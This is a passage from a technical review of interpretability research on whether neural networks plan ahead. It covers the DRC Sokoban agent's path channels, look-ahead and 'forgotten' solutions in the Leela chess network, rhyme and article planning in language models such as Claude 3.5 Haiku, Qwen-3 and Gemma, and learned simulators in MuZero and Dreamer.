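On this board, the network took a rule about the effects of pushes and applied it to squares that the box had not yet reached. It did this for two alternatives, and the result determined its move. This meets the definition of a simulation, at least for the box. However, Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels contain part of a transition model.

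A full simulation of Sokoban would produce a new board after each imagined push, showing the new positions of the agent and all four boxes. Neither group reports finding such future boards in DRC. Its path channels mark all the coming pushes on the present board, separate them only roughly into sooner and later, and have no separate labels for the four boxes. DRC extends all its routes in one pass, much as water poured into a maze finds the exit by spreading through every passage at once. This takes little computation, whereas a program that tried every sequence of ten moves would have more than a million to go through.

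The shortcut loses little for a single box on an open floor, because the box's position is nearly all that changes. It is riskier when one push changes what is possible for another box. The network handles some of these cases, such as two boxes with the same target or a box that would block a corridor, but it may only need to detect that two routes clash on the current board. The experiment at the corridor entrance supports this reading, since marking one square as part of the agent's path was enough to change what happened to the box beside it.

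The network rejects impossible routes, as the second condition requires, but it chooses between possible ones more by which connects first than by how many points each would lose. Taufeeque and colleagues present DRC as a confirmed mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They compare its path values to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the values don't measure the length of a route, although the agent loses points for every step. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner. When the researchers started it with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, that each lacked two squares, it chose the longer one.

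### What remains unexplained

On larger boards, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares, which suggests that the weights were only just strong enough for the boards used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, and, as they had predicted from their account of the kernels, the network then solved winding levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It had previously failed above 15 by 15. They also trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar channels and extension kernels in all of them, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most.

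But 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. Even for the box channels, a simple model's predictions from the visible board and the future moves had a correlation of only about 0.66 with the real values. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because the model ignored rejected routes and routes still under construction. They can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. They also can't explain why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route needlessly.

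DRC's design also made it easy for the network to learn to spread a route across a map. Its memory has the shape of the board, and its kernels connect each square to its neighbours from the beginning, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn from lists of moves which squares are neighbours. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence from a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment that suits its design less well.

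## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

The Sokoban agent's routes grew over several passes through the same layers, but the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) makes only one pass through its 15 layers. It can still choose a move that makes sense only because of another move two turns later. In normal play, Leela combines this network with a program that tries out many sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without that program.

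They distinguish look-ahead from search. Look-ahead means working out later moves along one line of play, while search means comparing several lines.

### A network with activations for every square

Leela's policy network takes a chess position and gives each legal move a probability. It plays well even without search: a bot using a slightly smaller version of the network alone reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The input already contains the whole board, so finding the present position with a probe would reveal nothing new. The open question is whether the network also represents later positions and moves.

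The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes words. Each square has its own activations at every layer, and attention heads can carry information between any two squares. To score a move, the output layer uses only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might likewise store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

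Leela's training also rewards look-ahead. Its developers trained the network to match the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so the network has to predict in one pass what those searches found by trying out moves.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A network that can look ahead may not need to in most positions, where familiar patterns are enough to find a good move. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as a move, so the opponent makes the second move and the player makes the third.

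The researchers filtered the puzzles using a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, because the puzzle was probably too easy. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves a probability below 50%, or in which the opponent's best reply was not obvious to the small network. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

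The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a piece offered there. The main effects are weaker in the other 17%, so the results apply best to a narrow class of sharp positions.

Activation patching also needs a second version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but barely lowered the small network's probability for it, then chose the one that changed the small network's preferences least. An enemy pawn that attacks the target square would affect both networks, so this procedure selects changes whose importance is harder to detect.

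### The knight sacrifice

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered position differs at h6, on the same file as h4, and the sacrifice no longer works.

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time. In an early layer, the largest effect came from patching h6, where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it came from h4, where the rook will land two turns later. In late layers it came from g6, because the output layer scores the knight move partly from that square.

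The same pattern held across the whole set. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log-odds of the winning move,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they left out that square, the first move's target and the altered square, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. That averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

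If h4 affects the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and a head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

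Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They tested only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. In each one, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. In the knight example, they would block the rook heads' links from h4, except the link to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5, while blocking heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, made little difference. This is their best evidence that the network encodes the effects of an action, because the piece is not yet on the target square.

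Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Given the first move's target square t₁, it scores every square y by

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c,

where h_y and h_{t₁} are the activations of the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is its prediction. In the example, the probe should choose h4 when given g6. A second probe then finds the square the piece comes from. Jenner and colleagues report that they can read the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, using activations from after layer 12. (Their layer-by-layer results are for the target square.) The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

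The interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe, because a network could also mark h4 as a good square for the rook based on a familiar pattern, without computing that a pawn will capture on g6 first.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues did not identify the exact algorithm. They found no large effect from patching the target square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, although a step-by-step simulation would have to include it. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They did not look for an encoding of the board as it would stand after the sacrifice. As with the Sokoban agent's routes, the network may attach future moves to the present board rather than produce a series of new boards.

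Their experiments followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two promising moves.

For longer lines, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same squares. Patching the target square of the fifth move, the player's third turn, affected the first move in most groups. The effect was strongest when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move, most clearly in lines with this pattern. This suggests the network applies a similar mechanism at different distances, which would be more efficient than learning a separate rule for each distance.

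Cruz concludes that the network considers moves up to the seventh, but the evidence for the seventh is much weaker. Patching that move's square had only a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights. The fifth move is a safer estimate of how far the network usefully looks ahead.

To test for alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and predicted with confidence how each line would continue. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the patching results contain 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

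This is reasonable evidence that the network represents both continuations and that each supports its own first move, but it doesn't show that the network compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens support for B tends to raise the probability of A. The layer-12 head also seemed to process the two lines independently. Two separate calculations whose scores are combined only at the output would produce the same results. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, researchers found the weights through which two routes compete. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

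Cruz also made up a position in which either of two moves would force checkmate. Leela chose neither, although the layer-12 head still attended weakly to the squares involved in both mates.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in real puzzles. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to find its preferred move at every layer. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but selected puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

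In one of them, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next turn. The network instead moves its queen back to c8, which loses.

| Point in the network | Queen captures on f1 | Queen returns to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| After the first layer | 45.7% | less than 0.1% |
| Four layers before the end | 59.3% | less than 0.1% |
| Two layers before the end | 88.3% | 0.1% |
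| One layer before the end | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the researchers supplied the position after the capture, it gave Black a 99.8% chance. For the position after the queen's return to c8, it gave Black a 0.3% chance.

A correct answer in a middle layer is not enough to establish look-ahead. In the table, the capture is already the favourite after one layer, probably because early layers favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, setting the one weight in the layer-12 head to zero reduced the capture's remaining probability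 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

They also tested whether the solutions in the middle layers depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end. Setting the same weight to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

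These results support the claim that look-ahead still operates when the network gives the wrong answer. They don't show that look-ahead produced every forgotten solution, since the winning move still ranked first in more than half of the puzzles after both cuts. Sandmann and colleagues regard the percentages as lower bounds because the information could also travel by other routes. But some solutions may have come from a simple preference for captures or checks.

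### A preference for safe play

The rejected moves have much in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious chess. To measure this, they used the scores for features such as king safety that programmers had written by hand for an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. For a score c, a layer's preference is

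Δc = Σₘ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)],

where s is the present position, sₘ is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to m. A positive value means that the layer tends to choose moves that raise the score. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attack.

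The researchers then steered against this preference by changing the activations one layer before the end so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of the change using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Changes in random directions helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside that set.

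This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. However, besides restoring rejected solutions, steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so steering toward them can help even when the network has not already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues found that favouring captures, checks and sacrifices accounted for part of the improvement, but three of the four safety-related directions worked better than this would predict. How the last layers produce the preference remains unknown. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the interventions on only one network.

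The failures don't seem to come from the training goal. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned from targets that favoured the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that caution helps the network in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. The last layers do help overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for the version without the last layer.

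In normal play, the search program corrects most of these errors. It found the winning move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 97.8% when limited to 800.

### Predicting behaviour from an algorithm

Researchers used what they learned about Leela's look-ahead to predict the effects of interventions. They could predict which square would matter in the middle layers, and that intervening on one attention weight out of about 1.5 million would often change the odds of a move. These predictions held even in puzzles the network got wrong.

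Knowing about look-ahead is not enough to reliably predict which move the network will play. In the example with the queen, someone who knew only about look-ahead would expect the capture on f1. Look-ahead did raise the capture's probability, but other parts of the network favoured safer moves more strongly. A computation can therefore influence the output without determining it. Predicting the move would also require knowing how strong the competing influences are and in which positions they prevail. So far researchers know only that sacrifices tend to be especially vulnerable to being overridden.

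A wrong move is also poor evidence that the network cannot find the right one. The winning capture had a probability of 88.3% two layers before the end, but an observer who saw only the queen's return to c8 would conclude that Leela cannot find a mate in two. The observer would also underestimate what the network can do after a small change to its activations or with a search program attached.

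## Language models that represent places, situations and later words

The networks described so far each learned from one small world with fixed rules. Large language models learn from text about almost everything, so researchers have no single board or map to look for. Some have tested whether the models encode particular things a text describes, such as the contents of a container or the location of a city. Others have tested whether a model chooses the last word of a line before it writes the rest of that line.

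### Situations, places and dates

In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave the language models BART and T5 short texts in which someone pours, mixes or drains coloured liquids in beakers. Probes could often read a beaker's current contents from the activations at the words that had introduced it. The researchers then combined activations from two texts, one in which the first beaker had been emptied and one in which the second had. The models tended to continue with instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty, so their output depended on a small-scale internal model of the beakers' state.

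In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and events from the activations of Llama 2 models. For places around the world, the probe's R² was about 0.9 in the largest model.

The main objection is that the map is already in the text. Newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a count of which words occur together places many cities roughly where they belong. If a linear readout of such counts does as well as the probe, the map isn't "learned" in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The coordinates became easier to read over the first half of the layers and in larger models, which partly answers the objection because it shows that the networks add something to the bare names. Some of that may only be the model joining names it receives in pieces. A stronger test would be to change a city's coordinates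 in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distances and directions change to match.

The objection is weaker for the beakers, because their contents depend on what happened and in what order. But when someone drains a beaker in a text, the word "drain" usually appears close to the beaker's name, so simple associations could handle the easy cases.

### A couplet whose ending comes first

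Language models write one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a model could wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for the second method in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained another network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of part of the model using features that each mostly represent one thing. They could then trace which features activated which others, and change those features.

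One prompt asked for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced this line back as follows:

1. At the end of "grab it", features for the sound of the ending become active.
2. At the line break, before the second line begins, these activate features for words that rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
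3. When the model is about to write the fourth word, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, and these favour "like".
4. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features also raise the probability of "rabbit" itself.

To test this account, the researchers changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the ending and also dropped the comparison that would have set up "rabbit". They could also insert words that didn't rhyme. For example, inserting "green" after a first line about moonlight produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting either "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. When the researchers tried one such edit at different positions, it worked only at the line break.

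These edits are good evidence that a representation at the line break affects the final word. The evidence about the words in between is less clear. The "green" feature responds to the word green in many kinds of text, so it might bring up "meadow" and "verdant" by association, without any planning. "Like a" is harder to explain this way because it isn't specific to rabbits. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan.

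### What counts as planning

Later studies needed definitions of planning that applied to many models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that makes the later word fit.

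Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably did not shape the choice of "is".

Both conditions are causal. Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from the activations isn't enough, since a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They tested this by giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second one that introduces an animal. A nonlinear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly all layers of Llama 3 8B. They then replaced the activations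 at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Llama and the Qwen models they tested switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the activations that the probe read weren't enough to determine the choice. It may have depended on activations at several positions, since the models could still attend to the first sentence.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for planning, both of which test a single feature. The first is future-token encoding. When the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, a later word of the text must be among the top results. The second is precursor influence. The researchers steer against the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue the text from there. The next token and at least one token between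 it and the later word must change, and the later word must disappear. A feature that encodes the later word but affects the text only immediately before that word counts as improvisation.

The two definitions give different results in some cases. Nainani and colleagues require the words in between to change, but only Hanna and Ameisen require those words to suit the goal. Hanna and Ameisen's simplest examples, such as "an accountant", have nothing between the word that must fit ("an") and the goal ("accountant"). Read literally, the criteria of Nainani and colleagues would reject these examples, although their paper describes the criteria as valid at any distance.

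### One word ahead

English articles can be used to test backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "a" or "an", and the correct choice depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 such descriptions. All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", accuracy rose with size among the middle models, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

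A second task used arithmetic problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is", because one dog remains. The smallest models wrote "are" and then gave the right number, 1. They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose the right verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found features inside the models that represented the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", and were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the successful models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five where a model had failed greatly improved its choice of article, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features didn't help.

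Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all the other features fixed, so that the direction for "accountant" could only affect the output directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including ones that stand for "say *an*". This is evidence that the model works back from "accountant" to "an", rather than the direction for "accountant" simply pointing partly towards "an". A model might also store "an accountant" as one long word, but it is unlikely to store "is 1 dog" that way.

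This ability doesn't extend to every similar case. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, even the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose the less common "la" at most 60% of the time, and few features for the noun were active beforehand.

### A whole line

Planning a rhyme requires looking further ahead, because the second line has several words before its end. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which is a good rhyme, but no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" combined. Two models can therefore do the same task equally well even if only one of them plans.

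Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In a typical circuit for a successful rhyme, the ending of the second line has little influence on most of the words before it. As the end of the line approaches, features that detect this become active, and attention carries the rhyme sound over from the end of the first line. When the researchers strengthened the line-ending features early in the second line, the models other than the smallest produced the rhyme more than two words too early.

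To test for planning, researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the next line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But they didn't seem to write the rest of that line to lead up to the new rhyme. With the last word removed and the edit still in place, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written under the edit.

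Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen-3 models among them. They didn't use transcoders. For each of ten families of rhymes, such as words in "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines, and steered with the difference between two averages:

s = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme).

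They added this vector at only one token. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The test of backward planning removes the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model supply the missing word. If the rest of the second line leads up to the rhyme, the model should often supply a word with the right sound even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

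The two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the models could still get a rhyme from it, which could hide a small contribution from the wording of the second line. Maar and colleagues' test detects even small contributions, but it also detects ones that arise late in the line. A line that ends "in the" makes "night" likely even if the model first represented the rhyme only two words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger models that prepare short phrases like this.

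Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. This supports the claim that the rhyme affects the second line, but is weak evidence that the model had chosen an ending by the time it began that line. The model gets the rhyme from the steered word, so changing the word's activation is much like changing the word itself, and any model that rhymes has to respond. Since many words in "-ight" have to do with light, the vector may also carry some of their meaning, which would help to explain "bathed in a golden".

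### Encoded at the line break, but rarely used there

The line break is a better place to look for information about the rhyme because it has no sound of its own, so any such information must have come from earlier in the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information that fourteen models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families encode at the line break with the information they use.

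They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would later write, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, the probes did far better at the line break than at the first few words of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the line break and the first new word grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. But in ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

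Ma and Rui then patched the activations. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations at the line break with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the rhyme depends on the activations at the line break, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

| Activations replaced in all layers | Gemma-3-27B | The other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| At the last word of the first line | 85% switched rhyme | 1% to 90% |
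| At the line break | 67% | 0% to 7% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B encoded the rhyme very clearly at the line break, but replacing it there had almost no effect. Like Network B in the corridor, they use information from elsewhere, in this case the last word of the first line.

In Gemma-3-27B, up to about layer 30 of 62, patching the last word before the line break redirects the rhyme, but patching the line break itself doesn't. In later layers, these effects are reversed. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer of rhyme information from the word to the line break to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carry between the two positions changed the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got by replacing the entire activation at the best single layer.

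The contrast between models is too large to be an accident, but the exact percentages come from five pairs of prompts, with twenty samples of each. "Only Gemma-3-27B" also refers only to the models Ma and Rui tested. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in two models, Gemma3 27B and the older Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't include. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the wording in the four couplets Maar and colleagues examined.

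A model may plan a rhyme without using the line break, since it can still attend to the last word of the first line later. If it does use the line break, it may have stored only a rhyme sound there, not a particular word. The patches in Gemma-3-27B changed which family of rhymes the line ended in. In Haiku, the Anthropic researchers could suppress one rhyming word and get another with the same sound, which is more specific evidence that the model selected its ending word in advance.

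| Study | Models | Does an edit change the later word? | Do the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, couplets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues, one couplet | Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the last word | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Usually, when they steered stories with the noun's features | Reliably only at 14B |
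| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | About 40% at 8B and 14B | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Yes, at the last word of the first line | More than chance in all 23 |
| Ma and Rui, couplets | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

### Planning in code

Programs also contain early choices that make sense only because of later ones. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the version of Gemma-2-2B further trained to follow instructions could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 got neither label, partly because the later word was often already in the prompt or the edit turned the output into nonsense.

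In one task, the model has to write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. It starts with "digits", the name of the list, so that it can sort the list in the next step. A feature for "sort" is active just before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with "max_num" instead, never sorted the list and produced a program that failed.

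Another of their cases is less convincing. The model must compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they report a feature that represents the planned "2" when the model opens the first bracket. But the earliest such feature is active on the word "find" near the start of the prompt, apparently before the prompt specifies what to find. Gemma's activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so this feature can't contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing it still led to a wrong program, which shows that an edit can satisfy both criteria by disturbing something else.

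The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes failed even when it had a plan. On the tetrahedral numbers, for example, it had features for the "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the model could already form.

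### A goal without a rollout

If writing a word counts as an action, then representing "rabbit" at the line break is a plan, though those who call language models passive would dispute that condition. The plan is not in itself a simulation, because a goal word could guide the line one word at a time, much as the taxi network's compass guided it towards its destination.

A little probability shows what this takes. Let c be the text so far, w a candidate for the next word and g the word the line should end with. Then

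P(w | c, g) ∝ P(w | c) × P(g | c, w).

The first factor on the right is how well w follows the text, and the second is how likely the line is to end in g if w comes next. To use invented numbers, suppose "like" and "a" are equally good continuations of "His hunger was", and that such lines end in "rabbit" 6% of the time after "like" and 1% of the time after "a". With "rabbit" as the goal, "like" becomes six times as likely as "a".

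The second factor is about the future. A model could estimate it by running through many possible lines and counting how they end, or it could have learned directly from millions of sentences that comparisons often end in animals. The experiments can't distinguish these two methods, because both make "like" more likely when "rabbit" is active.

If the model were running a rollout, its activations before it wrote "like" would have to contain information about "starving" as well as "rabbit", and changing the earlier step should change the later one. None of these studies reports such a sequence. Haiku did represent "rabbit" and "habit" at once, but as alternative endings. Nobody has shown that it worked out a line for each and compared the lines, in the way the Sokoban agent's routes competed for a square.

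Language models can take steps that they don't write down. The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". So the model used the state as an intermediate result, although a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside. Both steps concern fixed facts, though, and neither involves a change or an action.

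Ordinary training may put little pressure on language models to plan more. During training, the model predicts each word from the actual text before it. If it wrongly expects "a" where "an" comes next, it is penalized a little for that word, but it then sees "an" and can still predict "accountant". Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output have to continue from their own mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest that they may face more pressure to plan.

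## Agents and video models built with a learned simulator

The studies of language models found goals but no rollouts. Researchers know where rollouts happen in agents and video models with a built-in simulator, but they don't know what the simulator has learned. They can run the simulator by itself and compare each step with the real environment, so these systems are good for testing the methods used to find simulators in other networks.

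### The parts of a learned simulator

A simulator for the robot in the corridor would have three learned parts. An *encoder* turns a camera image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A *transition function* takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. *Prediction heads* are small networks that compute quantities such as the reward from a latent state. A program can simulate three steps right from cell 1 by encoding one image and then applying the transition function three times. The reward head should predict no reward for the first two steps and a reward for the third, when the robot reaches the charger.

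*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict latent states from those that predict observations. Video models such as DIAMOND predict observations. DIAMOND generates the next frame of a game from the last four frames and the player's actions, then uses the new frame as input for the one after.

MuZero, an agent from the company DeepMind, predicts latent states and runs its simulator before every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define it by three functions:

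s⁰ = h(observations), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

MuZero's encoder h produces the first latent state. The transition function g takes an imagined action a and returns a reward r and the next latent state. The head f returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each next action, and a value v, which estimates future reward. A search uses g to extend many lines of play, p to decide which lines to try and v to judge them. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero was an earlier agent that had the rules built in.

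In training, MuZero encodes a position from a recorded game and applies g to the next five actions of that game. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with the recorded rewards and the results of searches, but never compares a latent state with the board. The model can therefore leave out a lamp that flickers in the corridor without affecting the robot or the charger, and still predict all three quantities perfectly. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them, whatever its latent states stand for.

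Unlike MuZero, Dreamer simulates future steps only during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose latent state consists of a recurrent memory and a sampled part that represents the current input. One head has to reconstruct the input, so the latent state must keep much more of the scene than MuZero's. During training, the simulator produces imagined rollouts of 16 steps, and a policy network learns from them which actions lead to high reward. When Dreamer plays, this network picks each action from the current latent state without looking ahead.

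### Accurate for familiar actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's model on rewards, which its training does target. They trained agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they measured

error = | Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏuₖ |,

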